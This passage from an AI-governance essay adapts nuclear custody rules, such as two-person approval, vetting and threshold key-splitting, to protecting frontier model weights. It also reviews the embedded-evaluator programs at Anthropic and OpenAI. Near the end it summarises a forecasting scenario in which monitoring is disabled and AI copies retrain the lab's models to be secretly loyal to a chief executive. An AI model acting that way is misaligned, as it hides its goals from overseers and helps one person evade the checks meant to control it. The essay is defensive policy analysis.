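Government vetting would let officials deny or withdraw clearances, which would give them power over who works at an AI company. They might use it against people they disliked for reasons unrelated to security. But a clearance that only the government can revoke is one of the few things about an employee that a chief executive doesn't control.

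### Who runs the controls

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves nearly all of the authority with the company. Its rules for Red Zones come from the US government's standards for rooms where people handle classified intelligence. When a contractor builds such a room, a government official must accredit it before anyone can use it. The draft instead gives that authority to the company's chief security officer or a site security manager. It also replaces a government clearance with the company's own level 5 clearance.

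The company would also assign the sensitivity levels, decide which commands need two approvals and run the program that looks for insider threats. This is a sensible way to begin a voluntary standard, since no government agency has the job of accrediting AI labs and waiting for one could take years. The security officer is likely to know the building and its weaknesses better than a visiting inspector.

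But the chief executive can usually hire and fire the security officer, or direct the person who does. Suppose the chief executive asks for the private copy of the model from the election example. A custodian and a second employee, both of whom have passed screening, approve it in a Red Zone that the security officer has accredited, and the software records two valid approvals. The export might be slow, or require an encrypted drive that someone logs out of the building, but everyone whose agreement is needed works for the chief executive. The logs would help an investigator later if someone outside the company had the right to read them.

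The military arrangement has the same weakness, because a missile officer's certifying official is also the officer's commander. But the commander's superiors eventually include elected officials and a department that Congress can question. A private company's chain of command stops at its board, and some boards are much more independent than others.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Since September 2026, some labs have begun to give outsiders more access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside the company. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. In October, Anthropic extended employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

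Six METR staff have company equipment, space in Anthropic's offices, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has compared them to the bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in certain agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them.

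These limits greatly affected METR's first big report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely publish their highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether the redactions affected important findings. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment without being able to check much of the reasoning, though this is still better than having to trust only Anthropic's.

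Anthropic's embedded evaluators can talk to employees and follow how the company makes decisions about its models, so they might well hear about an improper copy of the weights. They could then report it, and the publicity could be a strong deterrent. But nothing Anthropic has announced gives them a share of a key or requires their consent before anyone uses a key. Anthropic wrote that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility" and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report what they see.

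The comparison with bank examiners is a little generous, because METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Examiners work for a regulator that can fine a bank or restrict its business, and the bank can't remove them.

### Outside evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower:

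- **Apollo Research** will look at whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.
- **Transluce** will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
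- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

None of these jobs involves watching who copies the weights or whether executives follow the rules. The evaluators' subject is the models' behavior.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. The group's staff get six weeks, starting in early December, and OpenAI must approve each person first. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce is taking no payment and will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are likely to include the strongest ones. The terms cover access, staffing, disputes and publication, but don't mention a key or any power to stop something.

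*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes another restriction on Apollo. If Apollo's staff learn something from talking to an OpenAI employee, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI presumably wants to keep rumors out of published reports, which is reasonable. But an outsider would be most likely to learn about a sanctioned misuse from a worried employee, and there might be no other evidence of it that an evaluator was allowed to see.

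Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI, is glad that OpenAI has done this voluntarily and with credible partners, but he argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's 12 September pledge to give embedded evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Many safety researchers made the same complaint to the press, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

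OpenAI's arrangement does include one body with some independence from management, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes to the committee, which will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns. This power is a kind of veto, and the most promising one at either company, but it applies to public releases and wouldn't stop someone from secretly copying a model's weights.

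No outside evaluator at either company appears to hold a key or a veto over access to the weights. The evaluators are more like the congressional committee that inspected NATO's nuclear bases in 1960, which had no key but reported that the custodians' control was failing. The committee had more power, though, because its members could summon officials and change the law, and the Air Force couldn't limit their visit to six weeks.

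EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by mid-December how governments could back embedded evaluators, including who would fund them and what would keep them independent. A lab would find it much harder to send away evaluators whom a government appointed and paid, whether or not they held a key.

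## Which parts carry over to holders of AI weight keys?

Most of the nuclear rules that stop a lone insider also work for model weights, though a lab has to loosen some of them because it uses its weights all day. The rules do little to stop the head of the lab, just as they do little to stop a president. But almost no decision about weights has to be made within ten minutes, so a lab could ask different things of its keyholders.

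### How weights differ from warheads

Counting the warheads in a bunker shows whether any are missing, and a count would have revealed the loss at Minot, which nobody noticed for 36 hours. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a lab can't rely on counting. It has to record every read of the weights and limit how much data can leave. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) gives this difference between fissile material and software as one reason to treat comparisons with nuclear institutions as "functional and institutional, not literal".

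A bomb can be used only once, but a thief can run a stolen model on as many machines as they can afford. The thief can also remove the safeguards that the company built around its product, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out. Newer models soon overtake a stolen one, though, while a warhead stays dangerous for decades. Even so, a stolen model that can help someone make a weapon can still do so after a better one comes out.

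Warheads spend nearly all their time in storage, but weights are in constant use. Thiergart and colleagues list four activities that need direct access to them: training, running the model, fine-tuning it (further training for a particular purpose) and studying its internal workings. A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), explains that many people end up with access to a large model's weights because many teams work on it. The company's first defense is to give access only to people who need it, and only for as long as they need it. A lab couldn't assign two people to every one of these tasks, so it has to choose a few that need a second person, such as copying, moving or altering the weights.

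The biggest difference is that people can misuse a model without taking it anywhere. Using a warhead is rare and requires codes from higher command, while a model answers requests all day from authorized users, and a harmful request can look much like a harmless one.

Even a weight key held outside the company gives limited control over the model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes model locking, in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training. The lab can train and test the model, but can't release or transfer it until an outside body supplies the decryption key. The paper acknowledges that this wouldn't stop the lab from misusing the model internally.

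Reactor fuel may therefore be a better comparison for model weights than bombs are. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes an international project that would send its trained model to licensed organizations, as an enrichment plant sends uranium to power stations. Power stations use the fuel every day while inspectors check that nobody diverts it. The licensees would also need monitoring, to stop them from copying the model or fine-tuning it to do dangerous things. Copying would be harder to detect than diverted fuel, because inspectors can weigh uranium but could not confirm that a file has never been copied.

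### Time to say no

Decisions about weights can usually wait for hours or days. A lab generally knows weeks ahead that it will move a model to a new data center or give a copy to a partner. Presidents decide alone whether to launch nuclear weapons partly because a missile might arrive within minutes, but a chief executive would face no similar deadline for exporting a model.

Requiring two keyholders can delay urgent decisions, such as restarting servers that crash at three in the morning. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can prove cryptographically which chip they are and what software they run. With such chips, the keyholders could approve a set of machines and programs once, and those machines could then restart without them. The keyholders would be needed again only to add a machine or change the software.

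A theft in progress is also urgent, but the safe response is to cut off access. A lab could let any one keyholder do that while requiring several to restore access. Nuclear forces can't easily allow this, because an enemy would benefit if one officer could disable the missiles. A lab can tolerate the lost money and annoyed customers from a one-day shutdown.

Because weight keyholders have more time, they can also gather information to judge a request. A missile crew gets a message of about 150 characters, while a weight keyholder can ask who wants the copy and why, read the contract and call a lawyer.

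But the leader also gets the extra time. A president with ten minutes to act can do little about a general who refuses except find another one. A chief executive with a week can argue with a keyholder, offer a bonus, or fire the keyholder and appoint someone more compliant. More time removes the main objection to a keyholder veto, but it also makes the veto easier to get around unless something protects the keyholder's position.

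### Sorting the nuclear devices

| Nuclear device | What a lab could do | Against a rogue employee | Against the lab's leadership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs who understand the task | Require approvers who can read the code and check the destination | Works | Works only if approvers can refuse and keep their posts |
| No pairing of two people with interim certification | Program the approval software to reject such a pair | Works | Fails |
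| Keeping knowledge apart from access | Give no keys to people who build or test the approval system | Works | Helps a little, since a leader needs more accomplices |
| Continuing review | Watch how keyholders use their access, and recheck their backgrounds | Mostly works | Fails if the leader controls the reviewers |
| No-lone zone | Apply it only to copying, moving and altering weights | Works for those tasks | Fails |
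| Coded lock | Keep part of the key outside the company | Works | Works for copying, but not for everyday use |
| Launch crews who can replace each other | Do the opposite, and require particular people or groups | Not its purpose | Fails unless reversed |

A lab can improve on the nuclear version of competent pairs because it can test them. Nobody can plant a rogue officer in a missile crew, but a lab can put fake malicious requests in the approval queue and count how many get through. With two hundred fake requests, it could measure a miss rate of 10 percent to within about four percentage points. In the earlier example, an honest partner who missed one wrong act in ten did more damage than conspiracy, so running these tests is probably the easiest useful step a lab could take.

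Keeping knowledge of a system's defenses apart from access to it is harder. The Defense Department bars people who know how to defeat a weapon's protections from the two-person teams that work on it, and a lab could likewise refuse keys to engineers who test its defenses. AI models complicate this because they now write much of the software. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about a chief executive's secret takeover, the company's own AI has an excellent understanding of where its development systems are vulnerable. The group suggests that ideally no person or AI would understand the whole security system. That seems a good aim, but it would be hard to achieve at a company that has one model review all its code.

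The reliability program also requires outside reporting, which private companies rarely copy. Each military service that handles nuclear weapons must send the Defense Department an annual status report on its program, and the department warns the services about bad trends in removals. A lab could report each year how many custodians it has, how many it removed and how many had only provisional clearance. These figures would reveal almost nothing useful to a thief, and a sudden run of removals would at least prompt outsiders to ask questions.

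A lab shouldn't copy the nuclear programs' emphasis on people who will carry out an order promptly. A nuclear officer's hesitation could weaken deterrence, but a weight keyholder who asks for another day does little harm. Interviewers could ask candidates to describe an instruction they would refuse, and treat "none" as a bad answer.

### What an employer can find out

American law lets a commander learn much more about a subordinate than a private employer can learn about an employee. The Defense Department's program can see a service member's health records without permission, but it needs authorization from a civilian or a contractor. A company has to work within employment law, and the following rules matter most in the United States:

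- **Medical checks.** Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer can't ask about an applicant's health before offering a job. After the offer, it can require a medical exam if everyone entering that kind of job takes one. Once someone has started work, further exams must be job-related and consistent with business necessity.
- **Psychological tests.** A test that can reveal a mental disorder counts as a medical exam. A federal appeals court applied this to a well-known personality test in 2005, in a case against the company Rent-A-Center.
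- **Drugs and alcohol.** A test for illegal drugs isn't a medical exam under the act, but an alcohol test is. States add their own limits. In 1990 a California appeals court sided with a computer programmer whom a railroad had fired for refusing a random urine test.
- **Lie detectors.** The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using them, with narrow exceptions such as the investigation of a specific theft.
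- **Credit reports.** An employer needs the person's written permission to get one from a credit agency.

A lab would therefore struggle to copy the Energy Department's yearly psychological interviews and random alcohol tests. It could argue that these checks are a business necessity for someone who can unlock a dangerous model, much as police departments argue for armed officers. But a programmer at a desk looks more like the railroad's employee than a police officer, so the outcome would be uncertain. Other countries have different rules, so a lab with offices in San Francisco and London might not be able to vet its custodians the same way in both.

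The law also limits what a lab can ask of custodians who leave. Thiergart and colleagues propose restrictions on former custodians, but California generally won't enforce a contract that stops someone from joining a competitor. A custodian could leave and start at a rival lab the next day, though they would still have to keep the old lab's secrets.

A company can fire an employee more easily than the Air Force can decertify an officer. The Air Force needs written reasons and a second official's approval, while most American employees work "at will", which means their employer can usually dismiss them without giving a reason. A lab's chief executive knows less about each keyholder than a squadron commander would, but can remove them with fewer formalities.

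An employee who refuses an order doesn't risk prison, as a military officer might, but would probably lose a salary and perhaps some valuable shares in the company. California forbids employers to retaliate against someone who refuses to take part in breaking the law, and its 2025 law on advanced AI protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Neither protection clearly covers a keyholder who refuses an order that is reckless but legal. Major Hering might have fared better at a technology company, but only if he could have shown that the order was unlawful.

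Government vetting could fill some of the gaps. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving AI developers wider access to government vetting programs as one form of voluntary cooperation. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society, lists vetting adapted for sensitive AI work as a priority, but not one of the top ten.

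The Defense Department's rules for nuclear contractors offer a model for AI labs. A contractor's employee who works with nuclear weapons has to meet the same reliability standards as a military officer, and the department decides whether they do. If it decertifies the employee, the contractor must take that person off nuclear work. An AI lab could accept a similar clause for its weight keyholders in a government contract. The chief executive could still fire a keyholder, but couldn't appoint a friend whom the government found unsuitable.

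That arrangement would also give the government power over the lab's staff. The AI Futures Project mentions J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The government withdrew his clearance once it no longer needed him and he had begun to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. If officials could remove keyholders as well as vet them, keyholders would have reason to fear both the government and the lab.

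### Counting the keys

In a threshold scheme with *n* keys, any *k* of them can open the weights. Let *c* be the number of keys whose holders will do what the leader wants. The other holders are outsiders in the sense that the leader doesn't control them. The leader can open the weights without the outsiders if *c* is at least *k*, and the outsiders can open them without the leader if *n* − *c* is at least *k*.

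In a 3-of-5 scheme, a leader who controls three keys can open the weights without any outsiders. A leader who controls two needs one of the three outsiders, but those three can also open the weights without the leader. In a 4-of-5 scheme where the leader controls two keys, the leader needs two outsiders and the three outsiders need at least one of the leader's people, but losing two holders locks everyone out.

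Many ordinary schemes can't require both sides to agree. Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* recommends setting *n* to 2*k* − 1, as in 2-of-3 or 3-of-5. This protects very well against accidents and theft, because the scheme survives the loss of *k* − 1 shares and a thief who gets *k* − 1 shares learns nothing. But if each side held at most *k* − 1 shares, the total would be at most 2*k* − 2, which is one too few. One side must therefore hold at least *k* shares and can act alone.

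Requiring both sides means *k* has to be larger than both *c* and *n* − *c*. If the lab also wants to survive losing any *L* shares, *k* can be at most *n* − *L*. Together, these conditions mean each side needs at least *L* + 1 holders. Surviving one loss takes two holders on each side, so a 3-of-4 scheme is enough.

The table compares some possibilities. The last column assumes that everyone the leader controls agrees and that each outsider independently refuses half the time.

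| Scheme | Keys the leader controls | Outsiders the leader must persuade | Can outsiders act alone? | Losses it always survives | Chance the order is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 3 | None | No | 2 | 0% |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 1 of 3 | Yes | 2 | 13% |
| 3-of-4 | 2 | 1 of 2 | No | 1 | 25% |
| 5-of-7 | 3 | 2 of 4 | No | 2 | 31% |
| 4-of-5 | 2 | 2 of 3 | No | 1 | 50% |
| Two separate groups, 2-of-3 in each | All 3 in the inside group | 2 of 3 | No | 1 | 50% |

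The 4-of-5 scheme blocks twice as many orders as 3-of-4 because the leader has to persuade two outsiders instead of one. But *c* might be wrong. If one supposed outsider is loyal to the leader, *c* rises to 3, and the leader needs only one of the remaining two.

The last row avoids part of this problem. The encryption key is split into two halves, and a separate group controls each half. Even an AI lab leader who controlled every employee in the building would need two people from the outside group. The design comes from work on treaties at Sandia, the laboratory that developed the coded locks. Simmons, who worked there, described schemes in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* in which each country has its own team and neither team can stand in for the other. The two-key Thor missiles worked in a similar way.

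Simmons contrasts this with a military hierarchy, where a higher rank must normally be able to do whatever a lower rank can. If two colonels or three majors can launch a missile, one colonel and two majors should be able to as well. A lab should not copy this hierarchy, because its chief executive could then stand in for any missing keyholder.

A published threshold can also mislead people in a few ways:

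- **Unequal shares.** Shamir shows how to give a company's president three shares in a 3-of-*n* scheme, so that the president can sign alone. Someone checking a scheme has to count the shares each person holds as well as the people.
- **The person who sets it up.** Whoever creates the shares in Shamir's basic scheme knows the key. If that person works for the leader and keeps a copy, the other holders' shares don't matter.
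- **Former holders.** Shamir's method lets a company issue new shares without changing the key, but the old shares still work together. If three holders of a 3-of-5 scheme quit and kept their shares, they could rebuild the key. The lab would need to change the key itself, which means encrypting the weights again.
- **Replacement.** Each outsider the leader replaces with a friend adds one to *c*. In the 4-of-5 example, two replacements are enough. If the leader can replace anybody, *c* is in effect equal to *n*, whatever the rules say.

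Replacement of keyholders matters most, because it can defeat every scheme in the table. A lab could require the remaining outsiders to approve any new holder of an outside share, and could delay each replacement by, say, 30 days so that others have time to ask why it is happening.

Fear of being locked out will push labs toward low thresholds. Simmons faced a similar worry about missile officers who lose contact with their headquarters in an attack. The solution was to give twelve officers shares in advance that were useless even if all twelve pooled them. In a crisis, the commander would send one more piece of information, after which any two officers could launch. The commander could cancel the permission later, provided the launch codes changed each time.

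A lab could use the same idea to recover from lost keys. Several employees would hold emergency shares that no one, including the lab's leader, could use until an outside trustee released the missing piece. The lab could then set a high threshold for normal use without the risk that accidents to two keyholders would make a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars unrecoverable.

### Is the nuclear model enough?

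A lab's head of security could make a good case that the two-person rule, vetting and locks are enough. They worry every day about foreign states and the employees those states might recruit, and the nuclear methods deal with employees fairly well. No head of a leading lab is publicly known to have stolen their own model.

A chief executive also has less power than a president. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to build an AI-run autocracy would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. Courts, police and regulators have authority over the head of a company that nobody has over a president giving a launch order. An employee who receives a criminal order can refuse and call the authorities.

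Outside keys also carry risks. Each extra holder is another person a spy could bribe. If a government agency holds the outside share, it gains power over the most capable AI systems in the country, and Amodei ranks governments, including democratic ones, as a more serious danger than AI companies. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that controls built into AI chips could reproduce the imbalance of power they are meant to prevent if they belong to one company or country. A weight key also can't stop misuse by people who already have permission to run the model, so a lab might take on these risks for little benefit.

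These are serious arguments, and the one about everyday use is the hardest to answer. But the argument that the law already restrains chief executives depends on somebody finding out what they did. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the copying may go unnoticed, and AI reduces the number of people who need to know about a plot. Amodei fears that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button," letting a handful of people run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. A president needs officers to pass on a launch order and turn the keys, but a chief executive with thousands of capable AI workers may need very few people.

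In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chief executive of a fictional lab has private access to an unmonitored model that never refuses a request. He already holds many administrative permissions, and he gets the rest from a few submissive employees by saying he needs them for a secret investigation of insider threats. He uses this access to get some of the monitoring and logging systems disabled, and copies of the AI then retrain the lab's models to be secretly loyal to him. The government then sets up an oversight committee, after an adviser tells the president that private companies wouldn't be allowed to control nuclear weapons. By then, the models the committee oversees are already loyal to the chief executive.

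The group's members put the chance of a chief executive becoming a dictator this way at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AI itself doesn't take over. These are guesses. The scenario requires that one lab is well ahead of the others, that its methods can give AI the goals it wants, and that nobody can check what goals the AI has. The group admits that the last two conditions are in tension, since it is hard to be sure the methods work if nobody can check the result.

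Even so, the scenario shows which actions a keyholder would need to control. Nobody in it takes the weights out of the building, so a key that controlled only copying would have stopped nothing. A rule that also covered retraining the model and turning off the monitors would have forced the chief executive to find a second person for each step. He did find such people, because they worked for him and didn't like to say no. The group notes that a better-run company would have limited his access and required several people to approve any increase. That would help only if some of those people didn't depend on his goodwill.

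Guarding computing power may work better than guarding the weight file. Retraining a leading model or running thousands of copies takes many machines for a long time, which is harder to hide than a single read of the weights. Amodei suggests that companies could publicly promise not to let single individuals use large amounts of computing power in unaccountable ways, and argues that ordinary corporate governance probably isn't adequate for AI companies. A lab could go further and require an outside approver for any very large job that an executive starts personally. This would cover some of the everyday misuse that a weight key misses, but not small jobs with a harmful purpose.

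The worry about governments is a good reason not to give one agency the whole outside share. The outside group might instead consist of a regulator, a nonprofit evaluator and a court-appointed trustee. At least two of the three would have to agree, so the regulator could neither open the weights nor block the lab by itself. The inside group would also have to agree, so the outsiders couldn't take the model.

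Sole authority to order a nuclear launch gets some of its legitimacy from the president's election, but nobody elects the head of an AI lab. A board can remove a chief executive, but boards answer to owners and donors, and some founders control their boards. Labs also mostly lack the urgency that helps justify sole launch authority. The case for leaving the top person unchecked is therefore weaker at a lab than in the White House.

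Giving someone outside the lab a key would cause some delay and add some risk of leaks. Those drawbacks seem worth accepting for copying or altering the lab's few most capable models, but not for older models whose weights would add little to what the public can already download.

The remaining difficulty is keeping the key outside the lab. A lab that hands out a share voluntarily can ask for it back, and the Atomic Energy Commission gave up its bombs through a series of reasonable concessions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors examine how a company makes decisions and divides responsibility, as well as its models and hardware. Such auditors could check who holds each share and who can replace the holders. Mitch and colleagues, who compared ways of getting AI companies to adopt security standards, expect the highest compliance from rules that a government enforces and the lowest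 from self-regulation. A contract with penalties might keep a cooperative lab to its promise, but probably only a law would stop a leader who wanted the key back.
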